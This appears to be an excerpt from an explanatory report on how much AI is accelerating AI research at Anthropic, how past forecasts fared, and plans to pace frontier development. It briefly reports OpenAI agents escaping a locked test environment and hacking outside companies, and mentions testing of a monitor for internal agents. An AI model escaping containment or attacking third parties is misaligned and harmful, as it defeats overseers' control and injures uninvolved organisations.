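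The estimated speed-up in research depends very little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster will shift time to other work. The eightfold rise in code output would then require them to code about 23 times as fast per hour, and the hours saved would make research 2.75 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding. Coding about five times as fast per hour would then be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and research would go 2.9 times as fast.

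When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate, based on coding alone, is about 2.5.

Kwa says that others at METR disagree, mostly about how much useful work a line of code represents. In METR's 2025 trial of developers, those allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for completed tasks. Taking the middle of that range would cut Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 and Kwa's estimate of the speed-up to roughly two. Because AI makes code easier to produce, people also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions a web page for watching long-running agents, and a project's statistics redone from scratch to check one result. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is barely useful, the real increase would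 be about 2.7-fold and the speed-up only 1.6.

In the quarterly figures, output rose from 2.5 to eight times the old level after AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier, so longer code probably doesn't explain most of that rise. The additional code could still be of little value, or be for products such as Claude Code, which earns money without advancing research.

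The estimate also depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. If it was 30%, an eightfold increase would speed them up by only 1.9 times, and if it was 70%, by 4.3 times. Kwa assumed half for simplicity and says he is quite unsure of that share.

Kwa then uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, to estimate how much faster researchers speed up research as a whole. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require them to work 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's requirement is higher, partly because her threshold is a doubling of all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the speed-up from AI as "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thought the speed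 of research might double within a year or so.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Developers have misjudged the effect of AI on their own work before. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, because it involved early-2025 models and partly reflected inexperience with the tools, but the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still relevant.

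METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February that the new data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026), mainly because many more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay away, which biases the measured speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time the work of developers who ran several agents at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the result as a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before.

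With the trial in difficulty, the evidence has to come from surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Any claim about speed may overstate the gain in value, since someone can finish three times as many tasks by taking on less important ones. Looking back, respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's trial measured a slowdown at around that time, although in a different group of people.

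Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 used a survey of the company's own staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields.

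Staff surveys are too weak to establish whether AI was transforming research, either in February or a few months later. Staff estimated that their output had increased about four times in the spring polls and about 12 times in the October polls. The increase probably did grow, since mostly the same people answered, but the polls used different methods and both figures are estimates rather than measurements. METR's estimate of a doubling deserves more weight because it starts from the models' scores.

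### The feedback loop

A one-off doubling would matter less than a self-reinforcing speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Whether the loop accelerates with computing power held fixed depends on the combined strength of all three stages.

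If each improvement leads to another 80% as large, the improvements shrink and add up to five times the first. If each leads to another 20% larger, they keep growing until something else changes. A lab could easily measure a doubling in either case, so METR's result alone doesn't show which one is happening.

Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase in useful labour. The third stage looks slightly stronger, since some recent progress came from reinforcement learning working unusually well. These are rival explanations of the same evidence, so anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to believe that progress became easier for some other reason.

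Computing power could become the bottleneck in the second stage. An agent can write ten experiments in an afternoon, but all ten may have to wait for the same chips. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cotra's square root corresponds to σ = 1. The table shows the rate of discovery relative to its starting level, assuming labour and computing power counted equally at the start and only labour grew.

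| Increase in labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 times | 2 times |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of AI labour would more than double the rate at which a lab finds better methods. According to Cotra, that rate must have risen by 2.5 to 3 times for AI to double all progress. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, σ = 0.5 is hard to defend, and Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about the strongest bottleneck views. A value of 0.7 would fit what has happened so far, but the acceleration would still end fairly soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding.

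Some methods may also work only in large models. Small experiments can't find these methods, however many agents run them, so research on them would move only as fast as labs add chips. That is still fast, since by Kwa's figures computing power triples every year. With his weights, this multiplies the effective research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI.

Davidson considers the evidence for a self-reinforcing acceleration real but far from overwhelming. Even without such an acceleration, he expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

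If chips become the scarce input, the shortage would mainly slow changes to agent training methods, which could advance only as fast as the hardware allows. AI labour could still produce new harness designs quickly.

### Whether the leaders pull ahead

A lab can use a model for research before anyone outside has seen it. METR dated each model in its analysis from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because that is when a model starts to affect research, regardless of its release date. If the best models do speed up research, the lab that has them benefits first.

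That head start may be short. Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as public models, and dprkay believes they are versions of the same underlying models. They scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public versions, or three weeks of progress at the current rate of about 29 points a year. But the unreleased model from November scored well above anything Anthropic sells.

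The effect on rivals depends mostly on how soon they speed up too. If a leader doubles its pace and a follower four months behind continues at the old rate, after a year the follower will be eight months behind, and the difference in ability will have grown from four to 16 months of progress at the old rate. If the follower also doubles its pace after six months, its lag will settle at five months, hardly more than at the start, but the difference in ability will be two and a half times as large as before, because each month of lag now represents twice as much progress.

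Rivals may speed up soon, since they can use the leaders' public models for their own research and most have capable models of their own. But they have fewer chips to run agents on, and that gap may widen because higher revenue pays for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic evidently believes that knowledge matters too, since it removed so much from METR's report.

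The public evidence on other labs is much thinner. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but it is even harder to estimate research speed from that share than from Anthropic's count, because a share doesn't show whether the total amount of code grew. The research groups METR and Redwood Research ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but they were testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents, so the work provides no evidence about how fast OpenAI's research is going.

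The gap between public models gives indirect evidence about whether Chinese labs have sped up too. By September 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were closer to the leading American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index than they had been earlier in the year. The gap should have widened if Anthropic and the other American leaders had doubled their pace while everyone else kept their old pace. Either the followers also sped up, through AI tools or by copying, or the leaders' extra progress went into models they haven't released.

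## What forecasters expected, and plans to slow development

Several well-known forecasters made numerical predictions about AI progress in 2025 and early 2026. Their record gives some idea of how far to trust predictions about the next few years.

### A forecast overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She put the chance of a result below about 15 hours at one in five, and the chance of one above about 40 hours at the same.

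METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That one model accounted for more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

METR's November figure was about 40 hours. Cotra's first forecast was too low, though the figure fell only just outside the range she thought likely. Her revised forecast looks too high, though METR's figures for tasks this long are rough.

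Cotra saw reason to expect a jump, because a project that would take one person a month usually divides into smaller pieces. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour pieces might therefore complete a project of any size, with other agents assigning the work. She doubted this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. The idea is still untested because horizons are near 40 hours.

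Her other January forecasts were mostly too low as well. She expected a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 174. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $110 billion a year by December. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

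A year earlier, she had overestimated 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She has now underestimated revenue two years running, while her benchmark forecasts went from too high to too low.

### Forecasters who expected a slower pace

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought agents might reach eight-hour horizons by that summer. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In August, Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, and he expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that pace gives a horizon of 15 to 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which version of METR's tasks is used to measure GPT-5. The measured horizon is about twice that long.

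Greenblatt also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he later raised it to just under 30% and called his guesses unstable.

Other forecasters accepted that growth had sped up but expected the faster doubling to fade in 2026 or 2027. Labs had begun with very little reinforcement learning, so for a while they could multiply the computing power they used for it. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the training budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget, and the doubling time would return to about seven months. At that pace, January's 4 hours 49 minutes would have become about 13 hours by November. The slowdown did not come in 2026 but could still come in 2027. That depends on how much further labs can expand reinforcement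 learning, which outsiders do not know.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was the best-known sceptic. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that what people were calling the year of agents would be a decade of agents. Fortune (2025) reported his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was at least ten years away.

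Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

Karpathy badly misjudged coding agents, but his forecast covered more than coding. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted at the time that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern a company might hire. An agent that can program for a week is some way from that, so the ten-year forecast could still prove right.

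Public opinion about agents changed much more suddenly than the measurements did. Sceptics had said that agents needed a new method, such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while in use. Wiblin could find no progress on any of the methods they had called necessary. He thinks agents improved because labs added data, computing power and reinforcement learning, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step.

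A small change in that error rate makes a large difference to an agent's chance of finishing a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden to someone who tries agents only occasionally. For the same reason, agents became useful for long programming jobs without anyone replacing the basic method.

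### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China pushes both to cut corners on safety. In the scenario, most of the economy is automated by about 2029. Even at launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author answered "sort of no" to whether the team really expected things to move this fast.

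Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later, then earlier again. Their forecasts are for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, their medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

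They calculated then that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario was too fast, but by much less than many readers expected in 2025.

Anthropic made the even bolder prediction that what it calls "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In another Redwood Research post, Greenblatt put the chance of this at around 6%. The deadline has not quite passed, but METR found in October that even Anthropic still needed human researchers for the most important work.

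### What "normal technology" predicts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that societies are slow to put inventions to use. They are often wrongly counted among the people who expected slow progress in AI itself, and they have complained about readers who accepted their view merely because GPT-5 was disappointing. In his July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan accepts that models are improving rapidly.

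The lecture divides technological change into four stages: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. It took about 40 years to learn to redesign the whole factory around motors that could be placed anywhere.

Narayanan's team also tested models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time, though only the first is easy to put to work on the tasks it can do. This is a better-supported objection to reading too much into time horizons than a general doubt about AI is.

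Narayanan is less convincing when he says that AI is nowhere near making the surprising connections that mark great scientific creativity. By then, as Wiblin mentions, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The claim about decades of adaptation can't be checked yet. It also excludes discontinuities such as AI that builds its own successors, so a sudden acceleration inside a lab would not be evidence against it.

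### Surveys and their wording

Surveys include people who never publish a scenario or appear on a podcast, but small changes in the question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, and the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

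METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked far fewer people a much more exact question. It asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

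METR then asked what they would forecast if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' forecast barely changed, moving to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the disagreement between the groups therefore seems to have been about whether AI would reach that level. They still disagreed sharply about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

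With eight experts, one or two people can noticeably shift a median, and METR warns that some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The 20% and 8% now look low, because METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled from an already fast baseline. But that estimate is measured in AECI points rather than effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last two years.

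### Which way the errors ran

The time-horizon forecasts made in August 2025 and January 2026 were too low, but the boldest forecasts of when AI research would be automated were too early. Cotra gave a 10% chance that during 2026 a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter, and nothing in METR's assessment suggests that any company could.

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for judging forecasters in general. *AI 2027* attracted attention because it was dramatic and had a year in its title, although its own authors thought that year was too early. Karpathy's forecast of a decade became famous because he co-founded OpenAI, and more famous when he changed his mind. A correct prediction in 2025 that horizons would double every four months would not have made headlines.

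Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all relied heavily on METR's chart, so a fault in it would skew all their forecasts in the same direction. Outsiders also have to judge from public models. Karpathy guesses that about 5,000 people can use the labs' strongest internal systems, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's own forecast suggests that access to such systems does not guarantee accuracy.

None of these forecasts was about how long a particular agent method would last.

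### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption matters because people who build AI systems have begun asking for the means to slow development.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that slowing AI development would probably be good if the world could do it together. Without that coordination, he expected development to continue at its breakneck pace (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

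A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

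Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law for frontier labs that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

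A lab would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress during the wait, because its researchers could keep using their older models. If the new model makes research s times as fast as before, a lab that waits T days loses T × (1 − 1/s) days of work at the new speed. METR's estimates imply that AI as a whole has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the newest model accounted for all of that speedup, a 90-day wait would set the lab back 40 days. The loss would grow as models became better researchers, reaching 72 days at s = 5.

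A wait like this would affect training methods first. Engineers could keep improving harnesses for existing models, and those harnesses might stay useful longer if stronger models arrived less often.

### Few leaders, many followers

Axios describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. The lead among the largest labs changes hands about every seven weeks, so a lab that waited alone could lose most of its advantage even if the delay were only 40 days.

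Having few leaders makes the problem easier. If each lab has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, and the labs act independently, the chance that all of them keep to it is 59% with five labs and 12% with twenty. In practice, one lab's cheating would encourage others, which makes a large group even less stable. A small group is also easier to inspect. Release dates reveal little about what a lab is training, so any wait may be believable only if Amodei's evaluators are inside the labs.

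Followers are the greater difficulty, especially those in other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known and adversaries can match frontier models within months, so restrictions would constantly erode. They would rather put the effort into making society harder to attack. They see more value in testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

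Their argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. If followers are four months behind and keep their pace, three waits that each delay the leaders by 40 days would erase the lead. But followers might also slow down, because they would have fewer new models to copy. A short wait therefore seems feasible without every follower's agreement, but a long one would need most of them to join, which is why the letter's request for an international effort matters.

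Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators better than it fits the wait. Assessments and evaluators cost a small lab a larger share of its budget than a big one, so they could protect the companies that asked for them. The wait is more likely to hold those companies back, because it applies first to whoever has the strongest model.

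Plans to slow development also face an objection under competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). For customers, an agreement to develop products more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. A slowdown is easier to arrange because there are few leading labs, but this also makes it look more suspicious.

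Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal requirement like the one Amodei proposes would avoid much of the antitrust risk, since each lab would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.
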